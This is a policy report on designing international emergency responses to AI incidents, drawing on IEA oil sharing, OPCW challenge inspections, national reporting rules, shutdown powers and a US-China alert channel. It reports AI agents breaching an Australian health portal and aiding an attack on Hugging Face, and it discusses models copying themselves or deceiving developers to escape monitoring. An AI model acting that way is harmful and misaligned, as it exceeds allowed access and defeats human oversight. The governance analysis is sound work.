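In March 2023 Guterres proposed the Emergency Platform, a way to start a joint response without waiting for governments to vote in each crisis. He intended it for "complex global shocks", crises that spread across many countries and sectors, as COVID-19 had. His examples included a release of dangerous biological agents and destructive activity in cyberspace.

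Guterres wanted the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the Emergency Platform whenever a shock was large enough. It would have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies. The Secretary-General would have consulted governments first, but would have made the final decision to convene it. Participants would have promised money or action, and the platform would have closed after a limited period. It could not have given orders, so its main advantage would have been an earlier start to the response.

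Governments would not accept even this. Some disliked giving one official the authority to decide that a crisis was under way, and others feared interference in their domestic affairs. In the Pact for the Future, adopted on 22 September 2024, governments agreed that complex global shocks need a better-coordinated response and affirmed the Secretary-General's role in convening states. But they left out the Emergency Platform and asked him only to consider how to strengthen the UN's response within its existing powers and in consultation with them.

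Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can bring any threat to international peace to the Security Council's attention, but cannot prevent a veto. Guterres used this power over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution calling for a ceasefire.

On 23 September 2026, Council members heard from AI researchers and company heads at a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what four of them wanted:

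- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid reporting and classification of incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
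- Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that an autonomous AI agent had helped to attack in July, suggested that firms should have to share full records of what their agents did.

These requests are much closer to the nuclear conventions than to Chapter VII of the Charter, which contains the Council's enforcement powers. None of the four is reported to have asked the Council to order anything, and Xinhua mentions no decision. Company heads have an obvious reason to prefer notification to binding orders, but Bengio, who has no AI company to protect, also focused on reporting and on agreements to make systems safe by design.

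### How the oil-sharing system works

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and several other countries they regarded as supporting Israel in that month's war. The importing countries could not agree on a joint response. Most of them belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which could act only if its members were unanimous. So in November 1974, sixteen governments founded the International Energy Agency and gave it a system that could start without a new political decision.

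Under the International Energy Agency's founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, every member must cut its consumption by 7 per cent and share the available oil if the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7 per cent of their normal consumption. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the compulsory cut rises to 10 per cent. A single country that loses more than 7 per cent can also receive help. It must absorb the first 7 per cent itself, and the other members make up the rest.

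A formula sets how much oil each country must share or may claim. Suppose the members together normally use 40 million barrels a day and lose 4 million, or 10 per cent. Savings of 7 per cent bring consumption down to 37.2 million barrels, 1.2 million more than the 36 million available. The members have to cover this gap from their emergency reserves, in proportion to the reserves each must hold.

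A member that normally uses 2 million barrels a day and is responsible for 5 per cent of the group's required reserves may use 1.86 million barrels a day after the 7 per cent cut. Its share of the reserve drawdown is 60,000 barrels, so it has a right to 1.8 million from its own production and imports. If it is getting 1.6 million, the other members owe it 200,000 barrels a day. If it is getting 1.9 million, it must give up 100,000.

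The staff of the International Energy Agency, its Secretariat, start the process:

1. The Secretariat consults oil companies and reports its finding that supplies have fallen by the required amount, or soon will.
2. A committee of government representatives meets within 48 hours to check the data, and reports to the Governing Board within another 48 hours.
3. The Governing Board, on which every member government sits, meets within 48 hours of receiving the report.
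4. The measures take effect unless the Board votes within a further 48 hours to stop them, limit them or change the timetable.
5. Governments carry out the measures within 15 days.

These deadlines add up to 23 days, and the Board can shorten them if it is unanimous.

The fourth step uses a reverse decision rule, under which the measures take effect unless members vote to stop them by what the treaty calls a special majority. Each country has three general votes, plus more votes based on its oil consumption. In the 2018 version of the treaty, 29 countries had 187 votes, of which the United States had 45. To stop the group-wide measures, opponents would have needed 22 of the 29 countries and at least 113 of the 187 votes. Any eight countries could therefore have kept the measures in place, as could the United States, Japan and Germany with one other country's support. To deny help to a single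 country in trouble, opponents would have needed 26 of the 29 countries.

If the Secretariat makes a finding, governments that oppose action have to collect the votes to stop it. If it does not, a government can ask the Board to make the finding, which requires a majority vote in favour. The International Energy Agency's official history (1994) describes this delegation to staff as a significant innovation. The founders wanted the trigger to be a technical decision because they remembered how the need for political agreement had paralysed them in 1973.

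The same rule applies in reverse when supplies recover. Once the Secretariat finds that the shortage has fallen below the threshold, the measures end unless a special majority votes to keep them. The treaty contains no explicit penalties, but its formula for sharing oil assumes that every country has saved the required amount and kept its reserves. A government that did neither cannot claim extra oil to make up for it, which removes one reason to cheat.

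### Six joint releases without the trigger

Iranian oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. According to the official history, the group's loss never approached 7 per cent, although some members had lost more than that by March 1979. The Governing Board agreed that month to reduce demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of consumption. This was a shared political aim without legal force or national targets, so it was hard to hold any one government responsible. Oil prices had doubled by December 1979.

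In May 1979 Sweden, whose shortage exceeded 7 per cent, asked for help under the sharing system. It was the only formal request in the twenty years that the official history covers. The Board found too little support and referred the case to the Secretariat, which attributed the shortage to special conditions, including a severe winter, price controls and reduced Soviet deliveries. Sweden got no finding, although it had met the numerical test. Several oil companies offered to consider ways to help, and the shortage eased without any sharing. In June 1980 the executive director, Ulf Lantzke, put the Secretariat's discretion in writing and excluded strikes, ordinary market fluctuations and interruptions that would soon end.

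Members concluded that a smaller loss of oil could also do great economic damage. In 1984 they adopted a more flexible procedure, with no minimum shortfall and with measures recommended to suit each crisis (Paterson and Fleming 2021, *The International Energy Agency*). Scholars still disagree about how often members have formally used it, because it is hard to distinguish from informal coordination. Today the Secretariat assesses the disruption, and members expect to consult within a couple of days, according to the International Energy Agency's *Oil security and emergency response*. If they agree to act, as they have six times, each contributes in proportion to its oil consumption.

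| Decision | Cause | Oil made available |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, partly through savings |
| September 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | War in the Middle East | 400 million barrels pledged, about 330 million released by mid-October |

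The last of these was by far the largest. After war broke out on 28 February 2026, exports through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried an average of 20 million barrels a day in 2025, fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level. All 32 members met on 10 March and agreed the next day to release 400 million barrels (International Energy Agency, 2026). They reached this agreement eleven days after the war began, whereas the formal procedure allows 23 days from the Secretariat's finding, not counting the time before it.

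The decision neither held any country back nor forced any to contribute. Japan was going ahead with its own release regardless, according to Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026). Germany and Austria announced releases in response to the request, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By 15 March, members had committed about 412 million barrels, according to the International Energy Agency's update (2026), slightly more than the target.

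Delivering the oil took much longer than agreeing to release it, because each country followed a timetable suited to its own circumstances. About 164 million barrels had reached the market by May, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026), and 325 million by early October, according to Xinhua's *325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves* (2026). By then diesel prices had reached record highs in many markets. Abnett and Hansen's *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (2026) reported that members agreed on 7 October to speed up the releases and prioritize diesel. A week later about 100 million barrels were still to come, and Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) noted that some countries had released more than they had promised.

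The 2026 crisis probably did meet the 7 per cent test. By May, Gulf producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day, while normal world consumption is a little over 100 million. When it lacks better data, the Secretariat assumes that members lose oil in proportion to the world, which would put their loss at around 13 per cent. This calculation is rough and leaves out which countries actually went short. But if the figure is approximately right, members preferred voluntary releases in the kind of crisis for which they had built the compulsory system.

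Governments had several reasons to avoid the formal trigger. The 7 per cent threshold was too high for the smaller crises. Compulsory sharing is also drastic, since a government would have to send oil to other countries while rationing its own voters. If it sells oil from its reserves instead, the market can decide where the oil goes, and its own drivers also benefit from the lower price.

Outsiders doubted early on that the sharing system would work. In 1981 the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, criticised its data errors, its lack of a comprehensive way to settle price disputes and its misleading picture of emergency stocks. They also noted that most disruptions would oblige the United States to divert imports to other members. In October 1990, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* called the 7 per cent trigger arbitrary and predicted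 that Japan and Germany would probably balk at sharing. The International Energy Agency tested its allocation procedure seven times between 1976 and 1992. The tests took many weeks and a lot of staff time, according to the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*.

The drawback of flexibility is that, without a fixed threshold, nobody can be sure when members will act or whether they need to. In 1990, Oil & Gas Journal complained that the International Energy Agency was dawdling. After the January 1991 oil release, the journal's *What IEA Has Told the Oil Market* questioned why a market with a growing surplus had needed the oil.

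The system's most important requirement has been that each net-importing member hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. In March 2026, members held over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and industry held another 600 million under government orders. Without this requirement, they would have had far less oil to release. Governments accepted a permanent obligation when there was no crisis, but kept their freedom to decide how to use the oil during one. An AI treaty could similarly require companies to maintain and test the means of shutting down a hosted model, even if governments would not let an international body order the shutdown.

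### Inspections at twelve hours' notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a bolder procedure, the challenge inspection. Under Article IX, any member state can request one anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The request must concern a possible breach of the convention and include the information behind the suspicion.

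The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, handles a request in three steps:

- The requesting state sends it at the same time to the head of the OPCW and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.
- The head of the OPCW checks that the request is complete and passes it on to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive at an airport or other point of entry.
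- The Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, so if both sat on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection. The inspectors go ahead if the Council misses the deadline, is divided or debates for too long. The convention expressly forbids the Council's deliberations from delaying them.

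The 12 hours are only the notice the host gets before inspectors enter the country. Under the convention's detailed rules on verification, the host can then negotiate over the boundaries of the site and has up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry to let them into it. In the meantime, the host must record the vehicles that leave the site, and inspectors may check some of them. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The host may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

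These delays are tolerable for chemical weapons because equipment is hard to move secretly and chemicals leave traces. They would be more damaging in a data centre inspection, because five days would be ample time to copy a model elsewhere and erase the original. An AI inspectorate would therefore need the host to preserve logs and freeze data transfers from the moment of the request.

The United States has for years accused Russia, Iran and others of breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW confirmed the use of a Novichok nerve agent against the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. In October 2021, 45 countries used a milder part of Article IX to send Russia written questions about the poisoning, which it had ten days to answer. Russia replied with questions of its own, and none of the 45 asked for an inspection.

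Governments' incentives probably explain why a power that is so easy to invoke has never been used. A government that requests an inspection makes a public accusation, and it may have to reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, because the suspicion was wrong or the evidence is gone, the accused state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accuser also risks a retaliatory request against its own laboratories. If the Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

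Governments have usually chosen less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. They can raise questions privately, ask the OPCW for technical help on their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, or support investigations by other bodies. In Syria, the OPCW created special missions to examine chemical attacks and gaps in the government's declaration. These missions produced considerable evidence but mostly depended on Syrian cooperation, while a challenge inspection is meant to work without the inspected state's cooperation.

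### What reverse decision rules can achieve

Under a reverse decision rule, a measure stands unless a large majority votes against it before a deadline. Opponents therefore cannot stall it by abstaining, asking for more information or failing to reply, as they can under an ordinary rule. In an AI emergency, such a rule could keep an urgent measure in force while governments argued about the facts.

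The rule has worked well where there are many cases to apply it to. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it, because adopting a ruling needed everyone's agreement. When governments founded the World Trade Organization (WTO), they made rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them, so adoption became practically automatic. But appointing appeal judges still needed everyone's agreement, and the United States blocked new appointments until the appeals court could no longer hear cases, in December 2019. Since then, a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by appealing it, because the court has no judges to hear the appeal.

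The WTO's experience suggests that an AI body should check whether one government can block any step on which an emergency measure depends. A rule that keeps a shutdown order in force is of little use if one government can prevent the appointment of the official who issues such orders, or withhold the budget for that official's advisory staff.

A reverse rule also does nothing until somebody starts the process, and political pressure tends to shift to that step. Oil sharing starts only after the Secretariat makes a finding, which it did not do for Sweden. A challenge inspection requires one state to accuse another. The same problem has arisen with the European Union's budget rules. Since 2011, a fine that the European Commission proposes for a euro-area country with an excessive deficit takes effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it. In July 2016, when Spain and Portugal were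 due for fines, the Commission recommended setting them at zero.

The person or state that starts the process faces most of the consequences if the decision is wrong, but shares the benefits with everyone else if it is right. Officials are even more reluctant when the power is larger, because starting the process could ration petrol in thirty countries or accuse a government of a grave crime. The longer a power goes unused, the more extraordinary its first use looks. The Security Council's power is just as drastic, but its members use it regularly, in measures ranging from an arms embargo to a war, and diplomats know from practice what a sanctions resolution looks like.

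A power can have value even if it is never used. The possibility of a challenge inspection may have discouraged some governments from hiding weapons, and the oil-sharing system may have calmed buyers in a crisis. Nobody can measure either effect, and deterrence weakens if a government thinks its rivals will never dare to request an inspection. OPCW inspectors rehearse challenge inspections in mock exercises, which maintains their skills, but requesting a real inspection still means accusing another government.

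An AI body could make it easier to act by having more than one way to begin and by keeping the first measure small. For instance, a technical secretariat could require a company to preserve its logs for 72 hours unless a vote stopped the request, which need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. If it did this several times a year, governments and companies would get used to the procedure on minor cases. They could then follow the same steps for a more drastic order, such as suspending a hosted model.

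## How governments handle serious AI incidents now

An international AI body would learn of most emergencies from governments, as WHO and the IAEA do, and the governments would usually learn of them from companies. Since 2025, several jurisdictions have made AI companies report serious incidents, but none of the main reporting rules requires anyone to warn a foreign government. In June 2026 an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian health portal, and the Australian government did not find out until September.

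### Reporting duties in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union has the most detailed timetable. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and to national authorities where appropriate. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain. The first report is due within:

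- 2 days, if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- 10 days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. After that report, the company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report early. But the deadlines depend on the kind of harm, not on how fast it is spreading, so a company whose model had copied itself onto outside computers would still have five days to report it.

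The California law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the emergency office.

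The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its parameters count only if somebody dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is harmed, provided it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

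New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will require large developers to report AI incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so for now an American developer's main legal duty to report an AI incident is to a state.

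China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. They also divide incident handling into the same four phases that China uses for floods and epidemics: preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

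The TC260 guidelines are advice to companies. China's strictest deadlines come from general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a significant incident, and most other network operators have four. These rules would cover an AI provider whose service suffers a serious attack or failure. It is less clear that they cover a company that has lost control of a model if no network has been damaged yet. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped.

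| Rule | Who must report | To whom | First report due | Duty to tell foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None, but officials may share information under confidentiality agreements |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None |
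| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, including AI providers | Mostly the provincial cyberspace authority | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | None |

Differences in definition matter as much as differences in deadlines. If thieves copy the parameters of a frontier model but have not yet used it to hurt anyone, the developer must report the theft within five days in Europe but has no duty to report it to California's emergency office. An international body that relied on national reports would therefore hear about the same event from one government and not from another, even if both were honest.

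A government elsewhere might not hear about an incident reported in California or the EU. California's officials may forward a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. The law does not mention other countries. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents requires the state itself to warn its neighbours. Several people have proposed a global reporting system for AI, but no general treaty requires states to warn each other about AI incidents.

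### Powers to restrict a model

An authority that receives an incident report may lack the power to act on it. California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million from large developers that break its rules, but it does not let the state order a model offline. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

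Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before such a measure, but the Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent to wait. It can therefore use the power in an emergency, although the Act has no separate emergency procedure and covers only the European market.

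The US government's legal authority to intervene in an AI incident is unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2026 that government reviews of new models are voluntary but that the administration reserves the right to intervene if a company continues despite safety concerns (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Bessent did not name the law that would allow this. One possibility is a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets the president close or take over communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. No one has tested whether it covers an AI model in a data centre, and a company could challenge its use in court while the model kept running.

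Chinese authorities can order a generative AI service to suspend operations if its provider has broken the rules and will not correct the problem. With the State Council's approval, they can also restrict network communications in a region during a major security emergency. The government could probably find the authority to stop a model hosted in China easily. It has much less control over open-weight models, which Chinese companies have published for anyone to download, because people abroad already have copies.

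Britain has no emergency powers law specific to AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has proposed giving the government power to restrict access to a model in an emergency. At present ministers would probably have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers can make them only if existing laws would be too slow or ineffective, and have never done so, even during COVID-19.

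A dedicated power would save time and make mistakes less likely, because officials could agree before an attack which company receives an order, what it must switch off and how it confirms that it has done so. But a British order would mostly affect access from Britain, and ministers would still depend on the company or the US government to stop a model running in Texas.

### Planning for crises that nobody can predict

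Governments usually decide what to prepare for by estimating how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) that this works badly for AI. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials consider less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Nobody can estimate that likelihood with any confidence for a new kind of danger. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the planners preparing for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

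The alternative is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. Defence planners and the US disaster agency, FEMA, already work this way. One of the study's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would detect this, which agency would be in charge and what legal power it would use to stop the model, even if they don't know how probable the scenario is.

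Mengesha and colleagues built their method in three steps:

1. They chose four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks) and described each with three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. Three such features give eight combinations, and they looked for a scenario to fit each one. This guards against a lopsided list. Twelve of FEMA's fifteen planning scenarios had been about terrorism.
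2. They listed 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". For each scenario, a rater first decides whether the capability applies, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.
3. They compared how the capabilities rank under different policies, for example favouring whatever helps in most scenarios, or insuring only against the worst.

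The pilot rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. In most cases, governments could not use the capability in time unless they had prepared it beforehand. Existing institutions coped better with biological attacks and cyberattacks than with loss of control or concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were both useful and irreplaceable, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail.

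Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under nearly every policy. The ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that could stop the crisis by themselves. Containing a model's deployment then ranked highest, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent. Coordination almost always helps but can rarely stop a crisis alone, which fits the Ebola response of 2026, where a fast declaration did not stop the virus.

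The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, and no capability received more than two ratings. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they preferred the more severe one, which may have made containment look more important than it would be in a typical crisis. They say they treat the ranking as tentative, and anyone designing an institution should too. For now, the method is more useful than the numbers. A government could work through such a scenario with its lawyers in a day or two and would probably find some gaps.

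### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

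The breach was an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, rather than an emergency. It is still a good test of the reporting rules because the company and the victim were in different countries. On the published facts, SB 53 would not have required a report to California's emergency office, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The EU's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches might have applied, but even then the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which would have had no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

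Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a serious breach. This makes sense when a hospital discovers that burglars have taken its records, but it works less well when the victim has noticed nothing and the company whose software broke in has the best evidence. A rule for AI agents would need to require the developer to warn the victim and the victim's government directly.

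A shorter deadline would not necessarily have helped, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer running large numbers of agents could take two months to notice what one of them did, report it within a day, and still be very late. WHO's 24-hour deadline has the same weakness. Rules on how closely developers must monitor their agents and how long they must keep the logs would therefore help at least as much as a stricter deadline.

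The delay did little harm in this case. But until the Australian government learned of the incident, it could not check for itself whether the agent had left anything behind, fix the weakness in its portal or warn patients. If the agent had been changing records instead, doctors could have relied on the altered records during those three months.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Later in 2026, OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic told the US government about a dangerous discovery before telling anyone else. On 5 December 2026, they announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate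 threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

The US government had evidently acted before the public announcement. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which learned of the discovery from a US government briefing, confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms in current use. Governments that the US had not briefed had to rely on public statements that did not name the algorithms.

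The companies volunteered this information. None of the reporting rules clearly covers a dangerous discovery that has harmed nobody, because they define incidents mainly by their consequences. An emergency body would want to hear about such a discovery well before anyone used it. The nuclear convention similarly applies to a release that is likely but has not yet happened.

Telling everyone at once would have been risky. The details could have helped criminals and spies attack systems that their owners had not yet repaired, and nearly two hundred governments would not have kept them secret for long. Telling only a small group was probably right for the first few days, but the first government to hear of a weakness can also exploit it. The NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so other countries have some reason to doubt that it will always warn them promptly. Since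 2021, China has also sought early notice by requiring makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days.

The joint statement identified which standards were safe without explaining how to break the rest, which suggests a way to warn others without spreading the danger. An international body could send governments a similar notice, confirmed by a few trusted experts, before the public announcement. It would still have to decide whom to tell first, and it would need the companies or the US government to share the finding.

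The episode also shows how much governments rely on making requests of companies. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), published by Digg, relays a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks.

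### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI companies, so a warning system between them would cover a large share of the models that could cause an emergency. In September 2026 they agreed to set one up, but by early December they had not said publicly how it would work.

On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for trade talks in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal did not involve American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This probably made it easier to discuss, because neither side had to give up anything in dispute.

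President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. Late that evening, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's State Council published a nearly identical sentence the next day but kept the term AI, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both the dialogue and the channel.

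They seem to have agreed only that a channel should exist. A week later, Bessent was still saying that he planned to propose a notification process, and he thought Beijing would accept it. Brown reported that his talks with He had covered AI agents that escape control and terrorists or criminals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent believed that the Chinese government had underestimated its own companies' open-weight models, and he mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

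On 10 November Bessent said he expected the planned channel to let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The two governments also planned to compare how they test models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

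Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. The main result Bessent reported was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The presidents were due to meet once more at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

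The first thing missing is a trigger. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's phrase about each country's own models is ambiguous. It is unclear whether the United States would have had to report the weaknesses in cryptography that American models helped to find, since they had hurt no one. It is also unclear who should send the warning if criminals in a third country misuse a Chinese open-weight model. The Chinese government might not know about the misuse, since the model would be running on someone else's computers.

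The channel's operators are also unknown. Bessent's Treasury, which negotiated the channel, does not run America's defence against cyberattacks. A warning about a runaway agent would have to reach engineers within minutes or hours. If the people who answer have no authority over AI companies or networks, they will spend that time looking for somebody who does. The nuclear convention avoids part of this problem by requiring each country to name a contact point available at all hours.

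Neither government has announced a response time or a duty to answer. A warning may be enough if the country that receives it can protect itself, for instance by disconnecting a targeted system. But if the danger comes from a model hosted in the other country, the victim needs a reply confirming whether the operator has switched it off.

Another weakness on the American side is that the federal government can report only what it knows. A Californian developer may take 15 days to report an incident to the state, which may then choose whether to inform the federal government. In a serious emergency the company would surely call Washington much sooner, as OpenAI and Anthropic did about cryptography, but a foreign government cannot be sure of that.

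### What the Cold War agreements added to a telephone line

Reporters compared the AI channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message between the two leaders could take half a day to arrive, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct link, which opened that August. It carried typed text rather than speech because officials wanted time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour. The superpowers first made important use of it in 1967, during the Six-Day War, to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing.

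The hotline also came with no rule about when it had to be used, and it worked because both leaders wanted to use it. A 1971 agreement added such a rule, requiring each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Governments could build an AI channel in the same order, first setting up the line and then adding a short list of events that each side must report, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control.

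Setting up a crisis line between governments is easier than getting them to use it. The United States and China have had a telephone line between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. The Chinese government has often treated such calls as a concession that it grants or withholds depending on the state of relations. A channel for AI would be more reliable if technical staff could send routine messages without a minister's approval.

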